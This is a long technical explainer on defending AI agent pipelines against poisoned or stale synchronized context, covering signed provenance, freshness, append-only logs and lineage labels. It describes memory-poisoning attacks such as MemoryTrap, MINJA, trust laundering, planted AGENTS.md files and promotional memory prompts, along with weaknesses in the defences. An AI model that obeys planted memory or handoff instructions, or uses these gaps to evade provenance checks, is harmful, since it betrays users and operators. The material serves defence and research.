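# Treating synchronized context as untrusted input: provenance and freshness checks for agent pipelines

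## What synchronized context is and why it arrives untrusted

Synchronized context is any state that reaches an AI agent as a copy and may be included in its model's input. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each step toward a goal and carries it out with tools, for example by searching a database, editing a file or starting a deployment. The context is the text the model receives for one step, typically its standing instructions, the user's request, some documents and the results of earlier tool calls. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything an agent carries over from yesterday or learns from another agent has to be copied to it. In a pipeline, each agent or service takes the previous one's output as its input, so a line of text may be copied half a dozen times before anything acts on it.

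The copies come in many forms:

- Shared memory: notes that one agent or session saves and another reads later, such as a user's preferences or the outcome of a past task.
- Retrieval indexes: searchable copies of documents, from which a system fetches passages that resemble the current query.
- Cached tool results: the answer to an earlier call (a price, a test result, a permission lookup), which the pipeline reuses instead of calling again.
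- Checkpoints: saved states of a whole run, from which a workflow resumes after a crash or a pause.
- Tool descriptions: the text in which a tool's provider explains to the model what the tool does and when to use it.
- Instruction files: documents such as AGENTS.md, which coding agents read from a project folder for guidance.
- Compaction summaries: condensed versions of a long conversation, which an agent writes when the original no longer fits in its context.
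- Handoff messages: whatever one agent passes to the next along with a task.

Such text reaches a model with little information about the circumstances in which it was written. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model reads its context as one flat sequence of tokens (word fragments), with no structural boundary between instructions and data. When several sources share the context, the model cannot reliably tell which one a passage came from, which is one reason code outside the model has to do the checking.

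### Five questions for the receiver

A synchronized copy stays untrusted until the receiver, the workflow that takes it in, has established where it came from, whether it is current and whether it belongs to the task at hand. Until then, the receiver may not use the copy to justify an answer, still less an action with consequences, even though most of what a replica holds is probably fine. The receiver has five questions to settle.

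1. Who wrote this, and from what?
2. Has anyone altered it since?
3. Is it still valid?
4. Does it belong to this task?
5. What may it justify?

A record's provenance is verifiable evidence of its writer, the channel it came through, and the material the writer derived it from. The writer should be a principal, meaning an identified user, agent, tool or service that holds its own key. A record is fresh if it is still valid when the receiver uses it. A binding is a verifiable link between a record and the task, call or state for which it is valid. The admission check combines provenance, freshness and binding to determine whether a record may enter the context and with what authority.

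Good answers to the first four questions do not settle the fifth. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes what influences a decision from what supports it. A false memory can cause an action while providing no support for it. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) similarly argues that a memory good enough to help write an explanation is not necessarily good enough to authorize a change in production. It also reports controlled tests by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev, in which a warning that stored context came from another agent cut one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. AAIF calls this "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary", which seems fair given that one case in three still got through.

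### A deploy rule and its replica

Suppose a company's policy service publishes the rule for production deployments. Version 7, last re-issued at 11:20, lets one reviewer approve a deploy. At 11:30 the service replaces it with version 8, which requires two reviewers. A release agent, which ships software once the rule allows it, reads the rule from a replica instead of the policy service. At 11:40 it has a release waiting with one approval.

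| Failure | What the agent finds in its replica | Question that exposes it | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | "Version 9: no reviewer needed", which the policy service never issued | Who wrote this? | Memory poisoning |
| Altered | Version 8, in which someone has changed "two" to "one" | Has anyone altered it? | Tampering, memory poisoning |
| Laundered | "Policy: one reviewer for urgent fixes", another agent's summary of a stranger's comment | Who wrote this, and from what? | Trust laundering |
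| Out of date | Version 7, word for word as issued | Is it still valid? | Staleness, replay, rollback |
| Applied to the wrong task | The current rule for the test environment, where one reviewer is enough | Does it belong to this task? | Misbinding, replay |

The table has no separate row for authority because the agent makes the same mistake about authority in every row. It lets a record decide a production release before anything has established the record's other properties.

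The out-of-date case deserves the most attention because Version 7 is genuine and unaltered. It was re-issued at 11:20, so it is only twenty minutes old, and a receiver that accepts anything less than an hour old would let it through. Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, makes a related complaint in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that companies mistake a memory's permanence for accuracy, when the instruction that persists may be a stale rule.

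The literature uses the following terms somewhat loosely. Memory poisoning covers most ways of getting harmful content into a store that an agent later reads. Trust laundering is Habler's phrase for mixing untrusted data with trusted data until the mixture passes as ordinary input. More generally, laundering means losing track of content's untrusted origin when an agent summarizes it, a trusted tool echoes it, or somebody repeats it. Replay means reusing a genuine, unaltered record where it no longer applies. Rollback means restoring a whole store to an earlier state that was once valid, which would bring back version 7 along with everything else from before 11:30. Misbinding means attaching a genuine result to the wrong request, as when a pipeline files one build's test results under another.

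### Encryption, synchronization and agreement

A secure connection to the replica changes little in that table. Transport encryption such as TLS lets the agent verify which server it has reached and prevents anyone from reading or altering the data in transit. But if a forged rule is already on the server, TLS delivers it intact, just as it would a real one.

A sync that finishes without error shows that the copy matched its source when the sync ran. If the source held a forged rule, the copy holds it too. If the sync ran at 11:25, the copy holds a rule that has since lapsed.

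Agreement among replicas helps rule out some faults, but it doesn't show that a record is correct or current. Distributed databases run protocols that give every replica the same writes in the same order, and some of these protocols keep working even when a limited number of replicas are faulty or compromised. But if a bad record comes in through the normal write path, every working replica will store it, as the protocol requires. Three replicas that all missed the 11:30 update will also agree on version 7, even though it is out of date.

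### The cryptographic basics

Cryptography can supply some of the missing evidence. A hash is a short fingerprint that a public function computes from data. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. A match shows that two copies are identical, but not who wrote them, because anyone can compute a hash. A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a tag from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares. Anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, so it cannot show an outsider which key holder wrote the message. A digital signature removes that limit by using a pair of keys. The writer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot produce it.

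Nonces and counters let a receiver check whether data is current. A nonce is a value used only once. The receiver sends a new random number with its request, and a signed reply containing that number cannot be older than the request. A counter only goes up, like the deploy rule's version number, so a receiver that has recorded version 8 can reject version 7.

If the policy service signs its rules and its private key is safe, the forged version 9 and the altered version 8 fail verification. Version 7 still passes at 11:40, and would pass next year, because its signature stays valid after the rule lapses. The test-environment rule also passes. The summary has no signature from the policy service, but it may have a valid one from the agent that wrote it, which a careless receiver might accept. The counter helps only a receiver that has already seen version 8, and the release agent has not.

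### MemoryTrap

Researchers at Cisco found a way to plant lasting instructions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and called it MemoryTrap. Claude Code keeps notes on the user's preferences and projects in files named MEMORY.md. In the version Cisco examined, it loaded the first 200 lines of these files directly into the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape everything the model does.

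In Cisco's scenario, a user asked Claude Code to set up a repository that somebody else had written. The agent noticed missing packages from npm, the public library of JavaScript code, and offered to install them, and the user agreed. npm packages can run scripts during installation, a legitimate feature that attackers are known to exploit. Here the script overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. It also edited the agent's global settings so that a hook (a command that runs automatically at a set moment) added text to the context before each prompt. The effect persisted after the session ended, the user switched projects and the machine rebooted. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to store an API key, a credential for an outside service, it recommended a source file under version control and gave no warning.

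Anthropic responded in Claude Code v2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. This gives memories less authority but doesn't establish who wrote them, and Anthropic's stated position suggests that this was deliberate. Anthropic treats the user's account on the machine as fully trusted, allows scripts running under that account to change settings and memories, and holds users responsible for vetting what they install. There is a reasonable case for this, since a malicious script with the user's full rights can do worse things than edit notes. But it makes the user and the install script the same principal, so provenance records kept at the account level couldn't distinguish them.

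OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, whose author took part in the Cisco disclosure, calls the change the right fix for the path the team found. The author also asks how many other agent tools still implicitly trust memory, summaries, hooks and local state.

### Memory poisoning as a class

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its ranked lists of software risks, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, according to the catalogue entry in TrustThink's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* (2025). The list includes memory and context poisoning as ASI06, and FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* shows it next to ASI07, insecure communication between agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes ASI06 as poisoning retrieval stores, memory or context windows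 to plant false knowledge, bias an agent's logic or trigger hidden behaviour across sessions or agents.

Early attacks of this type assumed that the attacker could write into the agent's memory directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user's access. In the medical version, the attacker asks routine questions about one patient and adds a remark that this patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent reasons accordingly and saves the exchange as a worked example. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter remarks, until memory contains an ordinary question about the first patient paired with an answer that uses the second patient's number. When a clinician later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the example, imitates it and looks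 up the second patient instead. Across three agents, the attack got its records into memory 98.2% of the time and produced the wrong reasoning 76.8% of the time. Because the agent wrote the records itself, a log that names only the last writer would show nothing unusual.

Those figures depend on all users sharing one memory bank, and apparently also on what that bank already contains. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical-records agent, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine records in place, two of them about the targeted patient. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate fell from 62% to 6.67%. With Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from about 53% to zero, even though nearly all the poisoned records were still stored; the model followed the correct examples instead. The test was small (one pair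 of patient numbers and two small, now old models), but it casts serious doubt on the headline rate. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) also objects that MINJA must store the same payload hundreds of times to be effective, which simple deduplication would prevent. However, Sunil and colleagues got their 62% with only two attack queries, though into an empty memory.

More recently, Dash and colleagues tested an attacker with even less access, who has no account with the agent and can only leave text where the agent will come across it, such as on a web page or in an email. That text can enter long-term memory through four channels: the agent obeys an explicit request to remember something, follows a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant, compacts a long conversation, or turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in six attack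 classes. Each case checks whether the payload reached memory and then, in a separate session, whether it changed what the agent did.

In the benchmark's tests, 34% of payloads reached memory on OpenClaw, and 17% of those influenced a later session. On Hermes the figures were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates within each attack class and averaging across the classes gives an end-to-end success rate of roughly 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from the software around the model. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Other models may behave differently, and in several domains the benchmark supplied the payload as a labelled block of external data instead of through a real tool call.

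The same paper reports tests of four existing detectors of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in input) on these payloads. PromptArmor, the best of them off the shelf, caught 84% of the payloads that contained a visible command or trigger or relied on conspicuous repetition, but only 42.5% of those that merely stated a plausible falsehood. This is probably the best single argument for provenance checks, because a false network policy can read exactly like a true one, and reading it won't reveal who wrote it.

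An agent with a poisoned record in memory may show few outward signs of it. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences. They completed 91% to 97% of clean tasks correctly, but poisoned memory shifted 55% to 67% of their responses toward the attacker's target. A filter that sanitizes memory reduced the overall rate to 27%.

### How far it has spread outside research

Security experts worry about memory poisoning because an assistant may act on a planted falsehood weeks later (O'Flaherty, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, November 2026). The clearest evidence of attempts outside research comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to write promotional instructions into the memory of AI assistants. Most were behind a "Summarize with AI" button, which opened the user's assistant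 with a prewritten request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and ready-made tools for building such buttons are freely available. Microsoft counted attempts, and how well they worked varied by assistant and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported earlier.

Fewer cases involve criminal intent, and most of those involve files stored alongside an agent's memory rather than the memory itself. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a planted AGENTS.md file found on the computer of a customer of the security firm Forever. The file was disguised as engineering guidelines and contained instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex to install a malicious package. Forever's software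 blocked the installation, and nobody knows how the file got there. In Forever's own tests, Codex followed the instructions in more than 90% of attempts, but the firm has a product to sell, and the figure applies only where the user has already worked in the folder. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public add-on skills for OpenClaw, judged 49 of them likely malicious and names one that fills the agent's memory with an attacker's content.

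Supply-chain attackers have also come close to agent memory, though apparently with other aims. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes a credential-stealing worm that spread through more than 400 npm packages in August 2026. It planted a hook in Claude Code's settings, so that starting a session in an infected repository could infect a developer's machine. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* covers an attack on MemOS, a widely used memory system for agents. The malicious code in one plugin ran every time the agent recalled a memory. The attackers could presumably have rewritten the memories too, but the security firm Socket, which analysed the code, reported stolen credentials and exposed prompts.

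## Recording and signing the origin of a record

A receiver can establish who wrote a record and whether anyone has since altered it only if evidence of both was created when the record was written. That evidence comes from the write path, the code that every new record passes through to enter the store. The host, the ordinary program that runs the agent and calls the model, takes five steps in the write path.

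1. It assigns the origin from the channel the text came through, such as a logged-in user's session or a connection on which another service has proved its identity. A web page that opens with "Message from the policy service" gets the origin "web page".
2. It fills in the metadata, such as the time and the sources.
3. It encodes the record as one fixed sequence of bytes.
4. It signs those bytes with the writer's key.
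5. It appends a hash of the signed record to a log that can only grow.

Most of the security depends on step 1, because the later steps only preserve the origin the host recorded. If the host let the model fill in the writer's name, an attacker could get the model to enter a false one, and the host would sign it.

*Epistemic Guard* (2026), a software package for tool-using agents, enforces this rule through its signing keys. It sorts content into seven classes by origin and derives keys for five of them, including explicit user statements and verified tool results. The other two, the model's own prose and untrusted tool text, have no key, so the package's public interface offers no way to sign them. However, all five keys come from one master seed, so anyone who obtained the seed could sign as any class.

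### The fields and what each one stops

The record format published in *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a defence for agent memory, is a good starting point. The table compares that format with what the deploy rule needs, using version 8 as the example.

| Field | Deploy rule, version 8 | In MemLineage? | What it helps to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record ID | A unique number | Yes | Confusing two records, for instance when deleting one |
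| Content | Two reviewers must approve | Yes | Altered text |
| Writer | Policy service | Yes | Forgery in another principal's name |
| Source hash | Hash of the approved policy document | Yes | Swapping the source document afterwards |
| Context hash | Empty, since no model wrote the rule | Yes | False accounts of what the model had read |
| Trust level | Trusted | Yes | Relabelling untrusted text as trusted |
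| Parent records, with weights | None | Yes | Laundering through summaries |
| Write time | 11:30 | Yes | Backdating by anyone except the writer |
| Nonce | 16 random bytes | Yes | Submitting the same write twice |
| Subject and version | Production deploy rule, 8 | No | Passing off version 7 to a receiver that knows of version 8 |
| Expiry | 12:30 | No | Using a lapsed record indefinitely |
| Scope | Production releases | No | Applying the test-environment rule to production |
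| Signature | Made with the policy service's key | Yes | Changing any field above |

Most of these fields have no effect unless the receiver checks them. For example, a receiver can use a nonce to detect a repeated write only if it stores the nonces it has seen.

Ouyang and Hou designed their format mainly to track untrusted ancestry, which may explain why it has no version, expiry or scope. Other designs supply some of these. The example signed memory entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) has an expiry date and a retrieval policy, which an operator could use to quarantine the entry or keep it out of other sessions. *MutMem* (2026) treats each change to a memory as a separate write. It hashes each signed change together with the previous change's hash, so nobody can reorder the changes or insert a new one in the middle without breaking the chain.

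### One record, one sequence of bytes

A signature covers bytes, and two programs can easily write the same record as different bytes. They may put the fields in a different order, add spaces or write 2 as 2.0. A canonical encoding allows only one form. MemLineage uses the canonical form of CBOR, a compact binary format, while several other systems use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785), which sorts the fields by name and removes optional spaces. In that scheme, a shortened version 8 looks like this:

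```
{"content":"Two reviewers must approve","expires":"12:30","issued":"11:30","scope":"production","version":8,"writer":"policy-service"}
```

*HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which human authorized an agent's work, gives a typical signing procedure. The signer builds the record without a signature, converts it to canonical form, signs the resulting bytes and attaches the signature. The receiver removes the signature, rebuilds the same bytes and checks the signature against them.

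A valid signature can fail verification if records have no canonical form, meaning one fixed way to write the same data. The docs.rs documentation for *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a library that connects agents, notes that the usual JSON tools in Rust and Python order fields differently, so a record signed in one language might not verify in the other.

If two different records produce the same bytes, one signature fits both. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) computes a tag for each memory from its content, session ID and timestamp, joined end to end. Taken literally, that formula gives the content "Approval limit: $500" with session ID "0042" the same bytes as "Approval limit: $5000" with session ID "042". Someone who can write to the store could add a copy of the record with the boundary between content and session ID moved, and its tag would still verify. The actual code may well separate the fields, and putting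 each field's length in front of it would close the gap.

Repeated fields cause a similar problem. If a record contains both `"reviewers":2` and `"reviewers":1`, the program that checks it may use one value while the program that acts on it uses the other. A strict decoder rejects such a record before the signature check. Ouyang and Hou's decoder also checks lengths and types before that step.

### A shared key or a key for each writer

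A host can protect those bytes with an HMAC, the most common kind of message authentication code, or with a digital signature such as Ed25519.

| | HMAC with one shared key | Ed25519 with a key pair for each principal |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create a valid record | Anyone who can check one | Only the holder of the private key |
| What a valid record shows | Some holder of the key made it | That principal's key made it |
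| If a receiver's keys leak | The thief can forge records from anyone | The thief gets only public keys, which cannot sign |
| If a writer's key leaks | The thief can forge records from anyone | The thief can forge that writer's records only |
| Replacing the key | Every holder needs the new key, and old records need new tags | Receivers add the new public key and can keep the old one for old records |

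An HMAC would be a poor choice in the release pipeline. The release agent would need the secret key to check deploy rules, so anyone who took over the agent could use the key to forge one. An HMAC is fine where the same trusted program writes and checks the records.

HMACs are faster than Ed25519 signatures, but the difference rarely matters because a call to a large model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. Sharma puts an HMAC check at under a microsecond. Ouyang and Hou measured a median of 27 microseconds to make an Ed25519 signature and 81 to verify one. They also found that checking and labelling eight retrieved records took about 0.7 milliseconds.

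Key replacement is a bigger practical difference. Sharma's design has one server key, and changing it invalidates every earlier memory. Sharma recommends changing it every 30 to 90 days, so the agent would lose the use of its long-term memory several times a year unless the operator re-tagged the old records. With key pairs, a registry of public keys can stop accepting an old key for new records while still using it to verify old ones.

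The registry also needs protection. Ouyang and Hou's registry rejects a second registration of the same principal and makes key rotation a separate operation, a design they attribute to mistakes in early development. If a second registration silently replaced the first, a partly trusted host could attach an existing identity to an attacker's key.

When a private key leaks, its owner has to revoke it and decide which of the records signed with it to keep. If the log already contained a record before the theft, the thief didn't write it. Confirming this requires a trustworthy copy of the log's state from before the theft. The records' write times aren't enough, because the thief can backdate forgeries.

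All of this assumes the attacker can't reach the private keys. The install script in MemoryTrap ran with the user's full rights, so it could have signed its planted notes with any key it found in a file under that account. Sharma recommends keeping keys in a secrets manager or a hardware security module and having a separate service do the signing. That protects the key, but anyone whose requests the service accepts can still get a record signed.

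### The append-only log

A signature on one record can't show whether other records are missing. An append-only log makes deletions and late insertions detectable, and a Merkle tree lets a receiver check one entry without downloading the rest. The usual model is RFC 6962, a standard written for public logs of website certificates.

Suppose the log has eight entries, with version 7 of the deploy rule as entry 5 and version 8 as entry 8. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains. This is the root. To prove that entry 5 is in the log, the host sends the receiver three sibling hashes:

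1. The hash of entry 6. The receiver combines it with its own hash of entry 5 to get a hash covering entries 5 and 6.
2. The hash covering entries 7 and 8, which gives the receiver a hash covering entries 5 to 8.
3. The hash covering entries 1 to 4, which gives the receiver the root.

If the result matches a root the receiver already trusts, entry 5 is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs 20. RFC 6962 also puts a byte with value 0 before each entry and a byte with value 1 before each pair of hashes, then hashes the result. Without these prefixes, someone could present a pair of hashes as an entry.

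The host can still prove that version 7 is in the log after version 8 arrives. The tree has a new root, but version 7 remains under it because an append-only log never drops an old entry. The receiver learns nothing about version 8 from the proof, which includes only a single hash covering entries 7 and 8. To find the latest rule, the receiver would have to search the log for newer versions and know that it had the latest root. An attacker who restores an old log together with its old root can defeat signed records altogether.

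In MemLineage, the host deletes a record by appending a marker, called a tombstone, that names the record and gives the reason for the deletion. The deleted record stays in the log and its inclusion proof is still valid, so a receiver also has to check for a tombstone.

Making proofs may become slow in a large log. Ouyang and Hou measured 16 microseconds per proof with 16 entries and 299 microseconds with 256 entries. They attribute the increase to the tree's logarithmic growth, but an eighteenfold increase for sixteen times the entries looks closer to linear. Their software probably does more work for each proof than necessary.

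### The receiver's checks in order

When a record arrives, the receiver should run its checks in this order:

1. Decode the record strictly and reject anything malformed.
2. Look up the writer's public key in the receiver's own registry. A key that arrives with the record is no use, since a forger would simply include their own.
3. Rebuild the canonical bytes and verify the signature. If this fails, drop the record and log the failure.
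4. Check that this writer may issue this kind of record.
5. Verify the inclusion proof against the most recent root.
6. Read the trust level and the parent records, and label the text accordingly before the model sees it.

The pipeline has to check the signature before using the trust level, because until then anyone could have written "trusted" in that field. In MemLineage, code outside the model reads the labels when deciding on a sensitive action, so the decision doesn't depend on the model to identify which records it used.

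Step 4, which is easy to forget, rejects the laundered summary because another agent signed it and only the policy service may issue deploy rules. Ouyang and Hou run this check before allowing sensitive actions, using a policy that lists which kinds of source may authorize each parameter of a tool call.

### Signing in MCP and A2A

Two open protocols carry much of the context that agents exchange. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other.

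In MCP, a server sends each tool's description and optional annotations, such as a hint that the tool only reads data. According to a March post from Model Context Protocol (2026), the annotation format has a title and four yes-or-no hints. It has no field for a signature, and the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A client's trust in a tool description therefore depends mostly on its trust in the server and the connection.

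The July revision of the protocol brings authorization closer to the OAuth standard, and signing isn't among the headline changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). OAuth helps a server decide which clients may call it, but it doesn't leave a signature on a tool's description or result that a later receiver could check. The revision also lets clients cache a server's tool list for as long as the server permits. If another workflow reads the cached list, it needs evidence of origin from whoever stored it.

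A2A supports signatures on agent cards, which describe an agent to potential clients, including its address, capabilities and login method. Under version 1.0, the publisher may sign the card and clients should verify any signature, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* by the gateway vendor API7. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent framework AG2, describes signing and verifying as separate options that the developer has to turn on. It also warns that if cards are unsigned, anyone who can substitute one can redirect calls to another host or remove a login requirement.

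The card's signature uses JSON Web Signature, a common web format, over canonical JSON. Before signing, the publisher must also remove fields that hold only default values, a step RFC 8785 doesn't cover. Software that skips this step will reject properly signed cards. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the signature identifies its key and includes an address for fetching it. Accepting any such address gives a client very little protection, because a forger can publish a key too. The client's trusted issuers must be chosen in advance.

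It is hard to tell how often anyone uses these signatures on the open web. The web-analytics vendor Lumar's page *A2A agent card* lists more than 150 organisations that support A2A, but Lumar found no public publisher of cards that it could verify.

*A2A Protocol*, an unofficial wiki page, describes a protocol for messages between agents in which servers must authenticate every request using credentials in the HTTP headers rather than in the message. The receiving server can therefore identify the caller, but if it stores the message without the headers, the next agent to read it can't. The receiving server has to record the sender and sign the record itself.

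### What SMSR's signatures stopped

The evaluation of SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) is a useful test of signing because Sharma measured signing separately from the rest of the defence. The experiment used a fictional company's policy assistant, running on Claude Haiku 4.5 with ten genuine policies in its memory. Across 15 scenarios, an attacker added false policies, such as a wrong spending limit.

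When the attacker wrote directly to the database without the key, the attack succeeded in 93% to 100% of scenarios. Checking the HMAC tags reduced this to zero, and the assistant still answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly. With a filter that looked for suspicious text, 87% to 100% of attacks still succeeded. Sharma offers a proof that no filter relying on content alone can guarantee protection. The proof is too broad, since a filter that rejected everything would be safe, but a useful content filter still can't reliably catch plausible falsehoods.

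The tags made no difference when the attacker was an ordinary user. The agent's normal write path tagged the false policies like any other memory, and the attack's success rate stayed between 93% and 100%. MINJA is also an attack by an ordinary user.

SMSR's second component tries to limit the damage from these authorized writers. It retrieves 20 valid records, draws five at random, and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times. A second model, the judge, classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer from the most common class.

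Suppose one of the 20 records is poisoned. Each draw has a 5/20 chance of including it, and the attacker needs it to appear in at least three of the five draws. The chance of that is 10.4%, which is the upper limit on attack success that Sharma's certificate guarantees under its assumptions. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. With three poisoned records among 13, however, about 80% of draws include at least one. The limit then rises to 94.5%, and the measured rate was 92.7%. An attacker who can write repeatedly can therefore undo most of the protection, unless the store is large or the operator limits how much each user can add.

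The judge is also a problem, because each scenario in the experiment came with a known correct answer and a known malicious one. It is hard to see how a judge would tell them apart in real use, and if it could, the system could discard every malicious answer and skip the vote. The method also takes ten model calls per question instead of one, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

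### Checking what happened

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, avoid the problem of authorized writers signing false records for one kind of claim. They study false notes telling an agent that it has already completed a safety step, such as validating the source of a medical record. An agent that believes the note skips the step. The attacker writes these notes through a compromised plugin that has permission to use the agent's memory, so their signatures would be valid.

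Their defence keeps a separate ledger of safety steps the agent has carried out. Only the trusted code that performs the steps can write to it. Each entry has an HMAC covering the action, its subject, its step number and the previous entry's HMAC, which chains the entries together. When the agent proposes to skip a step, the code looks for a matching entry for the same subject. If it doesn't find one, or the chain is broken, the agent has to perform the step. A shared key is reasonable here because the same trusted runtime writes and checks the ledger.

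Rahman and Kim tested this in three scenarios (medical records, question answering and purchases) with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Signing did no better than no defence against forgeries reworded to look ordinary. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time on both GPT models and 44% on Llama. With the ledger, the attack failed in all 900 trials, and the agents could still skip steps they had completed. Repeating the safety step every time also stopped every attack, but prevented those legitimate skips.

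The work is a preprint on older models, though the models matter less than usual. It assumes the attacker can't write to the ledger or change the code, so a result of zero mainly shows that the software works as designed. The result covers only decisions that the developer has connected to the ledger. A completed step never expires, which is a problem if the medical source changes after the agent validates it.

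### A genuine signature on a bad record

The ledger works because software can observe whether an action took place. Much of what agents remember can't be checked this way, so even with a valid signature, the receiver has to rely on the writer being correct and up to date. If an administrator types "one reviewer" where the company had agreed on two, the policy service will sign the mistake. It may also sign an outdated policy if nobody has entered the change.

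A deceived writer is harder to catch because its records are authentic and unaltered. The agent that wrote the laundered summary was doing its normal job and used its own key. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, signatures and a log, without ancestry tracking, stopped only one of three kinds of attack. The other two put content into memory under the agent's own valid signature.

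## Keeping track of origin through summaries and handoffs

The laundered summary in the deploy example, "Policy: one reviewer for urgent fixes", has a valid signature from the agent that wrote it. If that was a research agent that had read a stranger's comment on a public bug report, the record would not mention the stranger.

The release agent can detect the laundering only if the note carries a record of what the research agent had read before writing it.

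### Three ways to lose an origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three channels through which content can lose an untrusted origin:

- Self-summarization: the agent restates untrusted content in its own words and saves the result as its own note, as the research agent did.
- Trusted-tool echo: a trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied. If the research agent files the comment in the company's ticket system, a later search returns it as a result from the ticket system.
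- Manufactured corroboration: an attacker plants the same claim in several places, and a receiver that counts sources finds agreement.

Louck calls a trust signal malleable if an attacker can improve it through these channels without any trusted party's consent. Wording is clearly malleable, since a paraphrase can make a record look harmless. Louck argues, mainly against MemLineage, that recorded ancestry is malleable too.

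### How MemLineage passes on distrust

Each MemLineage record lists its parents, the entries that were in the model's context when the agent wrote it. An attribution algorithm gives each parent a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new text. Labels run from 0 (trusted) through 1 (derived from trusted) and 2 (derived from untrusted) to 3 (external, such as a web page). A new entry gets its label in three steps:

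1. Ignore every parent whose weight is at or below a threshold, τ.
2. Take the highest label, meaning the least trusted, among the parents that remain.
3. If none remain, label the entry trusted.

Suppose the research agent had both the stranger's comment (label 3) and the signed deploy rule (label 0) in its context, and τ is 0.3. If the comment's weight is 0.5, the note gets label 3. If its weight is 0.2, which is below τ, the comment is ignored and the note counts as trusted. Ouyang and Hou tested both weights in a similar setup, and the sensitive action went through when the weight was 0.2.

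They also prove that an untrusted label reaches the end of any chain in which every link's weight exceeds τ. The proof is by induction. If an entry has the label and the next link's weight exceeds τ, the next entry's maximum includes the label. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the weights are.

The simplest way to set the weights, called Coarse, gives weight 1 to everything the agent had retrieved. A second method has another language model judge each parent's influence. A third uses the attention values inside the model, which requires an open-weights model. Ouyang and Hou leave evaluation of this third method to later work. Because the judge has to read attacker-controlled text, the software passes it that text as quoted data and truncates long entries. An attacker who still got the judge to score every parent low would obtain a trusted label through step 3.

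When a parameter of a sensitive tool call draws on untrusted memory, the gate that reads these labels can refuse the call, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and have the agent try again, depending on the operator's policy. It can also replace only the suspect parameter if a trusted source supplies a value for it.

### The decay example

Ouyang and Hou consider a judge that becomes less confident at each step of a chain. The link at step K has the weight

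0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

At one step this is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. At five steps it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ = 0.9 × 0.2401, or about 0.22. The threshold τ applies to each link separately, so the untrusted label is kept only if the weakest link, here the last one, is above τ.

| Steps (K) | Weight of the last link | Highest tested τ at which the label survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.30 |
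| 5 | 0.216 | 0.10 |

In their introduction, Ouyang and Hou write that five steps require a threshold τ of at most 0.10, where a one-step measurement would suggest 0.30. The 0.10 is the highest value they tested that works for five steps, though anything below 0.216 would work. The 0.30 contradicts their own results, where it is the tested limit for three steps. A one-step measurement would allow 0.50, and in principle anything below 0.9. Tuning τ on short chains is therefore more dangerous than the introduction suggests. A lower threshold is stricter, which is easy to get backwards.

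The decay comes from a script, and a real judge may not produce it. Each link compares a note only with the one before it, so a fifth paraphrase could follow the fourth as closely as the first followed the web page. Under Coarse there is no decay, so the label survives any number of steps at any threshold below 1.

### What MemLineage stopped

The main evaluation ran three attack workloads from fixed scripts, without a language model:

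- The attacker's entries are signed with a key that isn't in the registry.
- A poisoned entry arrives by a legitimate route, such as a tool result or an uploaded document, and the agent stores it under its own key.
- The agent summarizes external text, and a later session acts on the summary.

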